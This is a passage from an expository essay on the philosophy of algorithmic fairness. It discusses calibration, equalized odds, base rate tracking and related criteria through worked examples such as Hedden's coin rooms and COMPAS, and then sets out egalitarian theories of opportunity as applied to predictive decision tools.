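| Tails predictions that are right | 7/8 = 87.5% | 6/10 = 60% |
| All errors | 4/20 = 20% | 8/20 = 40% |
| Share predicted heads | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
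| Average score, heads people | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, tails people | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The base rates are equal, so the impossibility results cannot explain these gaps. The gaps arise because most coins in room A are easy to predict, while every coin in room B is close to even. Equalized odds, statistical parity, predictive parity and both balance conditions all fail. Of the eleven criteria on Hedden's list, only calibration within groups holds, because a label of 0.6 means a 60% chance in either room. Since the algorithm is fair, Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. Those ten include predictive parity, which was Northpointe's own standard. The argument therefore rules out equal meaning of yes-or-no predictions as a requirement of fairness, but not equal meaning of scores.

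Hedden offers a separate reason to think calibration is necessary, since surviving one example does not prove that it is. If a score of 0.6 meant a different chance of reoffending for Black defendants than for white defendants, relying on it would seem to amount to treating people differently because of their race. Even so, Hedden says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary, and doubts that it is sufficient. A case by the philosopher Benjamin Eva, retold in Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, supports that doubt. A bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants scores everyone by postcode alone. Within each postcode, Black and white applicants default at similar rates, so the scores are calibrated, but the bank is plainly discriminating.

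Calibration can also conflict with the common demand that algorithms not use group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. Only an algorithm that uses room membership can then be calibrated in both rooms. Hedden is inclined to give up the demand in such a case.

### Whether people are like coins

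Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the argument does not apply to most machine learning. As Hertweck (2023) explains in a summary of the paper, you can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times. You cannot release the same defendant a thousand times, so a prediction about one person has to be based on what other people did. Equal error rates might still be necessary for predictions of this kind, which the coin case does not involve.

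Fleisher answers by changing where the labels come from. Suppose a factory makes coins in batches, every coin in a batch has the same bias, and each coin's label comes from tosses of other coins in its batch. The predictions now rest on data about other coins, yet the procedure looks as fair as before. This answers the objection as stated, but defendants still differ from coins. A coin's label is correct for that coin because the whole batch has the same bias, whereas defendants with the same record may have quite different chances of reoffending, so their risk score may be correct only on average.

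Hedden also extends the argument to human behaviour. If the people scored by any well-calibrated tool for predicting reoffending are sent into two rooms at random, the error rates may differ between the rooms, but the tool is not unfair to anyone because of the room they are in. This is true, but if the rooms held thousands of people, random assignment would give them nearly the same mix of risks and so nearly the same error rates. Large and lasting gaps between large groups need some other explanation. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike room membership, is tied to a history of oppression and influences which features people have, and that unequal error rates can be some evidence of unfairness. The coin argument shows only that the inequality is not unfair in itself. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* disputes even that for groups that are already disadvantaged, arguing that a model's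 worse performance for them can be a ground for criticising it, whatever happens afterwards.

### What a calibrated score says about one person

Defenders of calibration usually say it makes scores "mean the same thing" for members of different groups. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that it does not, because everyone belongs to many groups at once. Suppose a tool rates people from 1 to 10 and gives a score of 8 to the same number of people in each of eight groups. The table shows the share of these people in each group who have the predicted outcome.

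| | Black, aged 35 | Black, aged 20 | White, aged 35 | White, aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Women | 80% | 60% | 60% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, since 80% of the Black people and 80% of the white people who receive it have the outcome. It is also calibrated by age, but not by sex, since 92.5% of the men who receive it have the outcome and only 67.5% of the women do. Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8. Her chance of having the outcome is 80% based on her race alone or her age alone, 67.5% based on her sex alone, and 70% based on all three. Statisticians call this the *reference class problem*. A person belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the frequencies don't determine which class to use. Anyone who says that Emily's score means the same as a Black man's because the tool is calibrated by race is assuming,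 without argument, that race is the right class for both of them.

Developers can calibrate a tool for more groups, including combinations such as young white women, which may make it more accurate. But only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because one can always define a group of exactly the people the tool is wrong about. Hu adds that anyone who knew the right class for each person could look up that class's frequency and would not need the assurance that calibration is supposed to give.

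One response is to require calibration only for groups that matter socially, such as races. Hu replies that calibration would then be a guarantee about groups, and that it is little comfort to Emily that white people are scored correctly on average. Emily would have a point. But if a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of reoffending for white defendants and a 60% chance for Black defendants, judges who took the score at face value would detain Black defendants on weaker evidence. That seems a serious defect even if the tool has others. Hu's argument undermines one popular reason for valuing calibration, but Hu allows that there may be better ones. The argument also applies to the rival measure, because a false positive rate of 20% in a group does not mean that each member who would not reoffend had a 20% risk of being flagged.

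### Hiring without calibration

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, uses ordinary judgments about hiring to argue against calibration. In the example, a committee considers 500 men and 500 women for a type of job. Past discrimination has kept women from getting the necessary experience, so only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. The committee judges each applicant correctly 90% of the time, regardless of sex.

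| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 180 | 20 |
| Judged qualified | 194 | 66 |
| Judged qualified, and really so | 162 (84%) | 18 (27%) |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |

Researchers test for bias in hiring by sending employers identical applications under male and female names. This committee would pass the test, since changing an applicant's sex would change nothing. But "qualified" means something very different for men and women. If calibration is necessary for fairness, the committee is unfair to men and could reduce this unfairness by giving them extra points. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion. A man given a few extra points for being male would still have a complaint under calibration, even though the committee now favoured him over an equally qualified woman.

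Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that three claims cannot all be true: that a lack of calibration is not unfair in hiring, that it is unfair in sentencing, and that hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect. He would tentatively give up the claim about sentencing, but is more confident that the same standard should apply to people and algorithms. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (Lippert-Rasmussen 2024), a journal version of the argument, adds that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates defines fairness.

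But the committee's verdicts are not probabilities, so the case counts most directly against predictive parity, which Hedden also rejects. A defender of calibration could say that "qualified" describes how well an application meets a standard, whereas a risk score is meant to give a probability, and only a stated probability can mislead people about one group. This reply would distinguish the committee from COMPAS without holding machines and people to different standards. The distinction would not help much in practice if a court treated the score as a verdict.

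Calibration may also matter more in some uses than in others. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) argue that one conception of fairness requires different measures in different settings. They use Lippert-Rasmussen's own definition of discrimination, under which treatment generally has to make a group worse off to count as discriminatory. They argue that a recommendation system with uncalibrated scores can make a group worse off, because its members can expect to do worse by relying on the system's advice. But they also describe a decision-maker whose uncalibrated scores leave neither group worse off, because the error rates are equal.

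### Base rate tracking

Eva proposes *base rate tracking* as an alternative to calibration. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates, so that an algorithm treats one group as riskier than another only to the extent that the first group is riskier.

Eva's main example is an insurer that scores drivers by credit rating alone. Drivers with good credit get a risk score of 5%, and those with bad credit get 10%. Half of each age group has good credit.

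| | Risk score | Accident rate, young | Accident rate, old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good credit | 5% | 3.75% | 2.5% |
| Bad credit | 10% | 3.75% | 5% |

Young and old drivers with the same score have different accident rates, so the scores are not calibrated by age. Old drivers with good credit are safer than young drivers with the same score, and old drivers with bad credit are more dangerous. But the two errors cancel out, so both age groups have an average score of 7.5% and an accident rate of 3.75%. The scores therefore satisfy base rate tracking, and Eva considers them fair to both groups.

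Hu finds this unconvincing, because a careful old driver with good credit gains nothing from the leniency shown to other old drivers. Credit ratings also don't help predict which young drivers are dangerous, so the insurer has chosen a feature that predicts risk only among the old. Both objections seem right. An average can hide mistreatment within a group as long as other members benefit.

The coin argument refutes most other measures but not base rate tracking, because the average score and the base rate are both 0.5 in each room. More generally, any score that is calibrated within groups satisfies base rate tracking, because calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Base rate tracking is weaker than calibration, but it still conflicts with equal error rates. Suppose people who have the outcome average x in both groups, and everyone else averages y. A group with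 base rate p then has an average score of px + (1 − p)y, so the averages of two groups with base rates p and q differ by (p − q)(x − y). Base rate tracking requires this difference to equal p − q. If the base rates differ, x − y must be 1, which happens only if the scores are perfect.

A violation can also look harmless. Fleisher imagines a city that tests no houses for lead paint but gives every house the maximum score, because removing lead is cheap and missing it can poison a child. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead in their homes, so the scores violate both base rate tracking and calibration, but nobody has reason to complain. One could object that the city has expressed a decision as a number without estimating any risk. This objection doesn't apply to an example that Fleisher credits to David Gray Grant, in which a lender overestimates the risk that Black applicants will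 default, but only for applicants so safe that they all get their loans anyway.

### The case for equal error rates

People who would not reoffend have a strong claim not to lose their freedom, and that claim is equally strong in every group. This suggests that they should face the same risk of losing it, whatever their group. Grant argued in 2023 that fair procedure requires a revised version of equalized odds, and that this version avoids the objections to the standard one.

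In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), as Loi and Heitz report, Deborah Hellman distinguishes what an official should believe from what the official should do. Equal predictive accuracy bears mainly on belief. Deciding what to do requires weighing one kind of mistake against the other, such as detaining someone harmless against releasing someone dangerous. If the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate differs between groups, the institution may be weighing these mistakes differently for each group. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as possible evidence of unfairness but does not claim that fairness always requires equality.

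The two-group example from the COMPAS discussion shows how misleading this evidence can be. The court applies the same threshold of 0.5 to everyone, so it weighs the two mistakes equally in both groups. Yet the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is 1 in group A (20% and 20%) and about 0.12 in group B (5.9% and 50%). This makes the court seem to take much more care not to flag harmless members of B than of A. The ratios differ only because more people in A score 0.8.

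Robert Long (2020), in *Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*, objects to error rates because they depend on the mix of people in a group as well as on how the tool treats each of them. Suppose 300 more people with a score of 0.2 join group A, of whom 60 reoffend and 240 do not. The tool flags none of them and treats everyone else as before, but A's false positive rate falls from 20% (100 of 500) to 13.5% (100 of 740). The 100 people it wrongly flagged are no better off. They can complain that the tool made a mistake about them but, according to Long, the higher rate does not show that they faced a higher risk of error because of their group.

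Equalising the rates can also be a form of levelling down. To raise B's false positive rate to 20%, the court would have to flag 15% of the people in B who score 0.2. That is 120 more people, 96 of whom would not reoffend, and nobody in A would benefit. This is a good objection to raising B's rate, but the court could instead lower A's rate to B's 5.9% by clearing about 353 of the 500 people it flags in A. About 71 of them would not have reoffended, and they would gain a great deal. The other 282 would reoffend and harm future victims. Levelling down is irrelevant to whether the gain justifies that harm, which is a question about punishment and public safety.

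In *Algorithmic Fairness and Resentment* (2025), Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King agree with Hellman that fairness is about equal concern, but they argue that it depends on how much decision-makers care about people in different groups, which shows in the thresholds they choose. A court that flags members of A above 0.5 acts as if a wrongful flag were exactly as bad as a missed reoffender. If it flags members of B only above 0.8, then by the earlier formula for the best threshold, 1/(1 + k), it acts as if wrongly flagging a member of B were four times as bad as missing a reoffender in that group. Members of A would have good reason to resent this.

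By that test, the court in the example shows equal concern despite its unequal error rates, and would stop doing so if it adopted separate thresholds to equalize them. The test seems a better guide to an institution's attitudes than Hellman's ratio, because it does not vary with the mix of people in each group. But if detention does more harm to members of one group, for instance because they are more likely to lose their homes, equal concern may require a higher threshold for that group. The test also does not cover choices made before the threshold was set. A developer who gathers detailed records on one group and poor ones on another may care less about the second, even if the court applies the same threshold to both.

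### Attempts at reconciliation

Some philosophers hope to keep part of both readings. In *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, Beigang (2022) proposes assessing predictions and decisions separately instead of looking for a single criterion. Predictions aim at accuracy and can be unfair by being biased against a group, whereas decisions allocate some good and can distribute it unfairly. These two kinds of unfairness need separate remedies.

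Hedden reasons similarly, using the analogy of charging drivers to enter a busy city. The charge reduces traffic but is hardest on the poor. Cutting taxes for low earners is better than building exemptions into the charge. In the same way, a court might leave a predictive tool alone and change what happens to the people it flags. But perhaps nobody has the power or the will to make that change. A company that sells risk scores, for example, cannot reform sentencing. Hedden accepts that there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon a fair algorithm because of its effects, so judging its predictions separately from those effects may not settle what to do with it.

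Another proposal, in Beigang (2023), *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, is to pair people from A and B who are alike in the relevant respects and apply modified criteria to the pairs. If the score captures everything relevant in the two-group example, 200 people in each group can be matched at 0.8 and 500 at 0.2. In both matched groups, the false positive rate is then 9.1%, the false negative rate is 38.5%, and 80% of the people flagged reoffend. Matching removes the conflict, but it also excludes the 600 people who made the groups differ: 300 in A who score 0.8 and 300 in B who score 0.2. Anyone who thinks it matters that so many more people in A have high scores will feel that matching hides the problem. Fleisher adds that the method depends on idealized assumptions that real data often fail to meet.

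One can also keep equal error rates and weaken calibration. *Spanning* requires only that a group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores its members receive. It rules out a tool that gives everyone in a group a score above 0.5 when only a quarter of them reoffend. Unlike base rate tracking, it is compatible with equal error rates even when base rates differ. Suppose a third of one group and two thirds of another have the outcome. If everyone who has the outcome scores 2/3 and everyone else scores 1/3, both groups satisfy spanning and both balance conditions.

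But spanning lacks nearly everything that made calibration attractive. In this example, a score of 2/3 indicates certainty, so a judge who took it at face value would be wrong. Spanning also doesn't require a score to indicate the same chance in both groups. An algorithm could satisfy it by giving one person in each group a score of 0 and another a score of 1, whatever scores it gave everyone else. Spanning is therefore useful mainly as an addition to other requirements, and it shows that some protection against overconfidence is compatible with equal error rates.

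Hinsch denies that there is anything to reconcile. In Hinsch's view, a procedure treats people equally if its positive predictions are right equally often in every group, and so are its negative ones. Officials can use this information because they know what the tool predicted. A false positive rate describes people who do not have the outcome, and officials do not know who they are. Unequal error rates can also come from either different base rates or a biased tool, and one has to check the predictive values to find out which. Hinsch still treats these inequalities as a matter of distributive justice, which concerns whether the burdens on individuals are proportionate and whether benefits and burdens are distributed justly overall.

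Part of the motivation is practical, because if several incompatible measures are equally valid, companies can go "fairness shopping" and report whichever one suits them. Hinsch defended error rates as an index of fairness in 2023 and now considers that a mistake. But two cases that most people would judge fair fail the new criterion. In the coin example, predictions of heads are right 75% of the time in one room and 60% in the other. The hiring committee's positive verdicts are right 84% of the time for men and 27% for women. Both gaps are larger than the small differences Hinsch allows. The criterion also covers only the risk of error after the tool has made its prediction. Before that, a random member of A has a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged and a random member of B has a 4% chance, and it is not obvious why only the later risk should matter to whether a procedure is fair.

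Fleisher instead concludes from these counterexamples that none of the measures defines fairness, but any of them can be evidence of it. Fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of who committed a murder, even though a murderer can wear gloves and an innocent person's prints can be on the handle. Similarly, violating a measure can be a good reason to suspect a tool until someone finds an innocent explanation. The right measure depends on what a fair tool's results would look like in the setting. If borrowers use a credit score to judge what they can afford, one would expect a fair score to be calibrated. If repayment rates also differ between groups, one would expect even a fair score to have unequal error rates, so they would not be evidence of unfairness.

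This account also explains why equalizing a measure can achieve nothing. When the court flags 120 more people in B, the false positive rates become equal, but no member of A is treated any better, and any unfairness that the original gap was evidence of remains.

Fleisher thinks that in pretrial detention, COMPAS's unequal false positive rates can outweigh the evidence from its calibration, because harmless people lose their freedom. But given the groups' different base rates, the unequal error rates seem to be weak evidence against the software. They may be much better evidence of injustice in policing or in society, which Fleisher also considers. The drawback of this approach is that no figure can establish by itself whether a tool is fair. A regulator could not set a pass mark for risk tools without first deciding what fairness requires of a court, and would need a different pass mark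 for lenders or employers.

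## Egalitarian views on opportunity, luck and the worst off

Egalitarians hold that people are in some basic sense equals, and that institutions should prevent or correct certain inequalities between them. They disagree about which ones, a question the economist Amartya Sen put in a 1979 lecture as "equality of what?" Some philosophers answer welfare, meaning how happy people are or how far they get what they want. Others answer resources, such as income. Sen's answer is capabilities, meaning what people are really able to do. Still others think unequal welfare, resources or capabilities can be acceptable as long as people have equal status as citizens.

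These answers can conflict. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need more money than other people to get around the same city, so equal incomes would leave people with unequal capabilities.

### Decisions and what they are worth

The usual fairness measures count decisions, or mistakes in decisions, and don't track any of these things. A bank satisfies statistical parity if it approves the same share of each group's applications, even if one group mostly borrows to replace a car and the other to avoid eviction. Binns points out that most research on fair machine learning assumes that everyone values a given outcome equally. That assumption may be safe for jobs and loans, but it is doubtful for recommendation systems, where people disagree about which outcomes are better.

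In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) examine the assumptions about value behind fairness measures. They describe the benefit or harm to a person with four numbers, one for each combination of a positive or negative decision with a positive or negative outcome. Equal rates of positive decisions across groups guarantee equal average benefit only if a positive decision is worth the same to everyone, whatever their outcome or group.

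Their example is a hospital with an expensive new cancer drug. Over the next year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life. A treated patient loses nothing if there are no side effects, and 0.8 years if there are. If a patient has probability p of avoiding side effects, treatment leads to an average loss of 0.8 × (1 − p) years, so it is better than no treatment only if p is above one half. The hospital already treats everyone above that point. A smaller share of minority patients is above it, because the clinical trials included too few people like them, so the hospital treats a smaller share of the minority.

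To reach statistical parity by treating more minority patients, the hospital would have to choose people whom the drug will probably harm. A patient with p = 0.3 would lose 0.56 years on average with treatment and 0.4 without it. This conclusion depends on how bad the side effects are. If they took away 0.5 years instead of 0.8, treatment would help anyone with p above 0.2, and parity could benefit the minority. An auditor who looked only at treatment rates would record an improvement in both cases and could not tell them apart.

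### Formal, fair and luck egalitarian opportunity

Most egalitarians want people to have equal opportunities rather than the same amount of everything, but equal opportunity has several meanings. Under *formal equality of opportunity*, also called careers open to talents, anyone may apply for a position and the employer judges applicants only on relevant qualifications. An employer who requires a degree from everyone meets this standard even if prejudice keeps women out of universities.

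Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, equate formal equality of opportunity with removing the protected trait from a model's data. Removing the trait seems insufficient, because the model can still penalize a proxy irrelevant to the job, such as a hobby common among women, and formal equality forbids this.

John Rawls's *fair equality of opportunity* also covers how people come to be qualified. It requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever family they come from. It still allows naturally talented people to get better positions. Many *luck egalitarians* object to advantages that come from talent too, because people don't choose their talents any more than they choose their parents. They consider inequalities unjust when they come from unchosen luck,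 but acceptable when they come from choice.

Luck egalitarians then need to separate effort from circumstances, which is difficult because circumstances affect how hard people try. The economist John Roemer's solution is to compare people only with others in the same circumstances. Suppose ten students take an entrance exam for four college places, and five of them had private tutors.

| Rank within group | Score, tutored | Score, not tutored |
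|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 80 |
| 2 | 85 | 65 |
| 3 | 75 | 55 |
| 4 | 70 | 50 |
| 5 | 60 | 40 |

A college that admits the four highest scorers takes three tutored students and one who had no tutor. Roemer reasons that students are responsible for their rank within their own group, but not for the difference between the groups, which comes from their circumstances. Two students at the same rank in their groups have made the same effort, in the sense that matters, and should have the same prospects. The college should then admit the top two from each group, so the untutored student who scored 65 gets a place ahead of the tutored student who scored 75.

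Rawls would not simply endorse the first list, because tutoring affects scores, which makes them a poor measure of talent. A Rawlsian would rather improve the schooling of the students who had no tutors, while Roemer's method is for a college that has to choose students now.

The method's weakness is that it attributes all variation within a group to effort. The untutored student who came last may have been ill, or had nowhere quiet to study. The college could divide the groups further to account for illness and housing, but if it continued until each student was in a group of one, everyone would rank first and the exam would not matter. Someone has to decide which circumstances count, and Roemer proposes that each society do so democratically.

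### Fairness measures as kinds of equal opportunity

Heidari and colleagues use this tradition to explain what the fairness measures assume. They write e for effort, which covers everything a person can fairly be held accountable for, and c for circumstance, which covers everything else. Their version of Rawls's principle requires that for every effort level e and any two circumstances c and c′,

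F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e),

where F is the distribution of benefit u. People who make the same effort thus face the same range of results with the same probabilities. Roemer's principle replaces e with a person's rank within their circumstance group.

For a predictive model, they define u, a person's advantage, as what the person actually gets minus what their accountable features entitle them to. A worker who merits a salary of 50,000 and receives 45,000 has an advantage of −5,000. A perfect system would give everyone an advantage of zero. When a system gives some people more than they are due and others less, equal opportunity requires that these errors not depend on circumstance.

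Each fairness measure then corresponds to a view about what people are due. If people are due whatever matches their actual outcome, such as a loan for everyone who would repay, Rawls's principle becomes equalized odds. If everyone is due the same, it becomes statistical parity. Equal accuracy is a poor measure in this analysis, because it treats giving people too much and giving them too little as equivalent mistakes.

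Heidari and colleagues match equal predictive values to Roemer's principle, assuming that people are accountable for their predicted risk and that the actual outcome is what benefits or harms them. They compare this to drunk driving, where the law gives the same punishment to everyone who takes the same risk, because only luck separates those who crash from those who get home safely.

But this match loses much of what is distinctive about Roemer's view. The proof treats a yes-or-no prediction as having only two ranks, one for each answer. In the two-group example from the COMPAS discussion, the system flags the riskiest 50% of group A and the riskiest 20% of group B. A person who is riskier than 70% of their own group is therefore flagged in group A but not in group B. The proof gives different ranks to these two people, whom Roemer would rank the same. Roemer's method for the college places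 actually leads to statistical parity, because it takes the same share of each group.

The analysis is more useful for explaining the impossibility results. If equalized odds and predictive parity rest on incompatible views of what people are accountable for, usually at most one of them is appropriate in a given setting, so there is less reason to regret that a system cannot satisfy both.

### The justifier

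Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, offer a more general principle that does not mention effort. They call the feature that makes it acceptable for one person to expect more than another the *justifier*. It might be need, responsibility or desert, depending on what the decision is for. Their principle, *fair equality of chances*, requires people with the same justifier to have the same expected benefit whatever their social group. Write U for the benefit, J for the justifier, and g and g′ for any two groups. Then for every value j of the justifier,

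E(U | g, J = j) = E(U | g′, J = j).

The two-group example shows how the choice of J determines the measure. The first three columns below describe the moral assumptions, and the percentages come from the example.

| Justifier | Benefit or harm | People compared | Group A | Group B | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual outcome | Being flagged | Would not reoffend | 20% flagged | 5.9% flagged | Equalized odds |
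| Actual outcome | Being flagged | Would reoffend | 80% flagged | 50% flagged | Equalized odds |
| Prediction | The outcome itself | Flagged | 80% reoffend | 80% reoffend | Predictive parity |
| None | Being flagged | Everyone | 50% flagged | 20% flagged | Statistical parity |

If only a person's later conduct can justify a flag, the court must compare people with the same conduct, and the system is unfair to harmless members of A. If nothing can justify treating one person worse than another, the court must compare everyone. (This last case comes from Baumann and colleagues; Loi, Herlitz and Heidari derive only the other two.)

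The case for predictive parity is stranger because it changes the benefit as well as the justifier. If the prediction were the justifier and the flag were the harm, any system would pass, since everyone with the same prediction gets the same flag. To get predictive parity, one has to treat the outcome itself as the benefit or harm. That makes little sense for defendants, who are harmed mainly by detention. Loi and colleagues give the example of a company that lets amateurs drive Formula 1 cars and recommends the experience only to those it predicts will survive. Survival is the benefit, and the recommendation is the justifier, on the theory that people who ignore a warning have a weaker claim to safety. Those who receive the recommendation should then be equally likely to survive, whatever their group. Loi and colleagues concede that they chose this theory to fit the measure.

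Their example for equalized odds is more natural. A city gives cash to keep children in school, and only children who would otherwise drop out have a claim to it. Black and white children with that claim should be equally likely to get the money. If Black children drop out more often, those who miss out on the money will be more likely to drop out than the white children who miss out. They accept this apparent bias in favour of white children as a consequence of the principle.

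They also distinguish injustice from unfairness. Every innocent person a court convicts suffers an injustice. The procedure is unfair only if these mistakes fall more heavily on a *socially salient* group, meaning one whose membership affects how people treat each other across much of social life. If courts convict 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men, that is at least somewhat unfair, even if something other than race explains the difference. If they convict more innocent people born on even dates than on odd ones, the extra convictions are unjust but not unfair.

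Loi and colleagues reply to Hedden's coin argument, in which a fair procedure has unequal error rates for people in two rooms. They argue that the people in a room are not a socially salient group, so the example cannot show that unequal error rates between races are fair. Their reply relies on the intuition that group inequality matters in itself, and they say that they do not try to give a deeper argument for this. The reply is unlikely to persuade anyone who accepts Long's objection that error rates depend on the mix of people in a group.

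### Equality, priority and having enough

All the measures so far require groups to be equal in some respect, which a system can achieve by levelling down. Philosophers have proposed several other ways to judge a distribution. Let U_A and U_B be the expected benefit to each group under some decision rule.

- *Equality* requires U_A = U_B.
- *Maximin* chooses the rule that makes the smaller of U_A and U_B as large as possible.
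- *Priority* chooses the rule that maximizes k × (benefit to the worse-off group) + (benefit to the better-off group), where k is greater than 1.
- *Sufficiency* requires both U_A and U_B to be at least some threshold t. (Computer scientists also use this word for equal predictive values, which is unrelated.)

Suppose a lender can choose among three rules.

| | Benefit to A | Benefit to B |
|---|---|---|
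| Rule 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Rule 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Rule 3 | 14 | 5.5 |

Equality permits only rule 1, which is the worst of the three for both groups. Maximin selects rule 2, because B does best under it. Priority with k = 2 selects rule 3, which scores 25 against 21 for rule 2. It selects rule 2 only if k is above 10. Sufficiency permits all three rules if the threshold is 5, but only rule 2 if it is 6. As *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) explains, maximin, priority and sufficiency tolerate inequality for different reasons.

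Maximin is usually associated with Rawls, who allowed inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. But Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, and it does not follow that each lender should apply the principle to its own customers. A lender's worst-off customers may be well off compared with people who never apply for a loan.

Heidari and colleagues tested a maximin method on data about crime in 1,994 American communities. They trained one model to maximize the benefit to the worse-off type of neighbourhood, subject to a limit on prediction error. They trained another with an existing method that reduces differences between groups in over- and underprediction. The second model almost eliminated these differences but left the disadvantaged neighbourhoods much worse off. This shows that equalizing errors can harm the people it is meant to help, but not how often it does,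 because the researchers made up the formulas for how much each neighbourhood benefits. Baumann's *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also identifies fairness constraints that leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

Another problem with group averages is that a rule can raise the average benefit in the worse-off group by helping its richest members, while the poorest people in both groups get nothing. Priority makes more sense when applied to individuals, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off.

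### Whose interests the measures represent

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, recommends roughly this approach, judging algorithms by their effects on everyone's welfare. Kasy, an economist, argues that most fairness measures instead encode the decision-maker's interests. In one of Kasy's examples, a company promotes the employees whom an algorithm expects to add most to its profits. The algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one is likely to have children and the other to care for elderly relatives, which would make them less available outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system is unbiased because it maximizes profit, as intended. On the witness's view, the company need only show that an inequality is profitable to justify it.

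Kasy supports the charge by proving that a perfect predictor satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity, and that the largest possible violation of either shrinks as an employer's profits approach what perfect prediction would earn. This does not hold for statistical parity, which even a perfect predictor can violate.

The proof does not fully support the charge, because it compares the employer's profit with what perfect knowledge would yield, and real employers have only limited information. In the two-group example, suppose the score is an applicant's chance of succeeding in a job, and an employer profits on average from hiring anyone who scores above one half. The most profitable policy is to hire everyone who scores 0.8, but this violates equalized odds by a wide margin. An employer who had to satisfy equalized odds would earn less.

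The remaining objection is that the measures accept the decision-maker's target as a legitimate reason for inequality. This objection is serious when the target is profit but weaker when the target is something people need. In the school example, comparing children who would otherwise drop out reflects the children's interests rather than the city's. So the objection seems to be about the choice of justifier, which Loi and colleagues leave open.

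Kasy also shows that equal decisions need not produce equal welfare. Suppose a promotion adds one unit of welfare, and members of one group start one unit worse off than everyone else. If the company promotes the same share of both groups, the gap remains one unit. To close it, the company would have to promote everyone in the disadvantaged group and nobody else. Few egalitarians would recommend that, which suggests that taxes and public services are better tools than promotions for equalizing overall welfare.

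Measuring effects on welfare is also difficult. To estimate how a promotion affects a certain kind of employee, researchers need to compare similar employees who were and were not promoted. They cannot do this if an algorithm always makes the same decision about people with the same features.

### Individual and group fairness

Binns (2020) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that fairness to groups and fairness to individuals do not fundamentally conflict. Many computer scientists think they do, because if a college lowers the score it requires from a disadvantaged group, an applicant with a higher score may lose a place to someone with a lower one. This seems to violate the requirement to treat similar people similarly. Binns argues that the real disagreement is about why the groups' scores differ.

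If the admissions panel believes that members of one group score 100 points lower on a standardized test because of the obstacles they face, it can treat an applicant from that group with 1,500 points as similar to one from another group with 1,600. This is still individual fairness, but with a different view of which applicants are similar. The same belief about unjust obstacles would lead the panel to adopt statistical parity. If the panel instead believes that the gap results from people's own choices, it can compare raw scores or require calibration within groups, neither of which corrects for the gap.

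| Cause of the disparity | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare raw scores | Calibration |
| Unjust structures | Compare scores adjusted by group | Statistical parity |

This is persuasive as an account of what people are arguing about. A rejected applicant who complains about losing to someone with a lower score assumes that the scores are comparable, and the panel can dispute that. But the measures in each row are not interchangeable. In the exam example, the average gap between tutored and untutored students is 19 points. If the college adds 19 points to each untutored student's score, it admits the top two from each group. The college would also satisfy statistical parity if it admitted the untutored students who scored 40 and 50 instead of their classmates who scored 80 and 65. Comparing adjusted scores rules this out, so the individual standard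 still protects people whom the group standard does not.

More than one row will usually apply in part, because some of a gap may come from choices and some from obstacles. The panel would need to know how much comes from each, since a luck egalitarian's verdict depends on it.

### Choice, circumstance and care

Luck egalitarianism seems to imply that developers should use only features people have chosen. COMPAS would do badly by this standard because it includes questions about family and friends. Binns observes that people do not choose their family or whether they grow up in a neighbourhood with more crime. Luck egalitarians would therefore object to these questions even if the answers were not correlated with race.

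Most features are harder to classify as choice or luck. A prior arrest, for instance, depends partly on where the police patrol. An employment gap might result from a decision to travel, an illness or a recession, but the dataset usually records only the gap. To tell these cases apart, a developer would need to know about people's circumstances, upbringing and relationships, which datasets seldom contain. Some critics doubt that any feature is free of the influence of oppressive social structures. If they are right, no feature would count as a matter of choice.

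Even separating choice from luck perfectly might not give the right answer. Elizabeth Anderson objected in 1999 that luck egalitarianism abandons people who give up paid work to care for dependants. Because they chose to do this, on the standard view they have no claim to compensation for being poor. The passed-over employees in Kasy's example are in a similar position. If having children or looking after an elderly parent is a choice, a luck egalitarian seems to have no objection to an algorithm that penalises them for it.

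Two defenders of luck egalitarianism, Jens Damgaard Thaysen and Andreas Albertsen, reply that people should bear the disadvantages they create but not those they merely move from one person to another. A child or a frail parent needs care whoever provides it, so a carer takes on a burden that already exists and should not be left worse off for doing so. The same reasoning applies to someone who stays in a high-crime neighbourhood to help improve it, a case Binns suggests for risk scores.

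The reply works well for these cases but less well for parents, who arguably did create the need for care by choosing to have children. It also makes the developer's task harder, because the developer would need to know why a person lives in a postcode as well as the postcode itself, and a model that gave credit for good reasons would encourage everyone to claim them.

### Standing as equals

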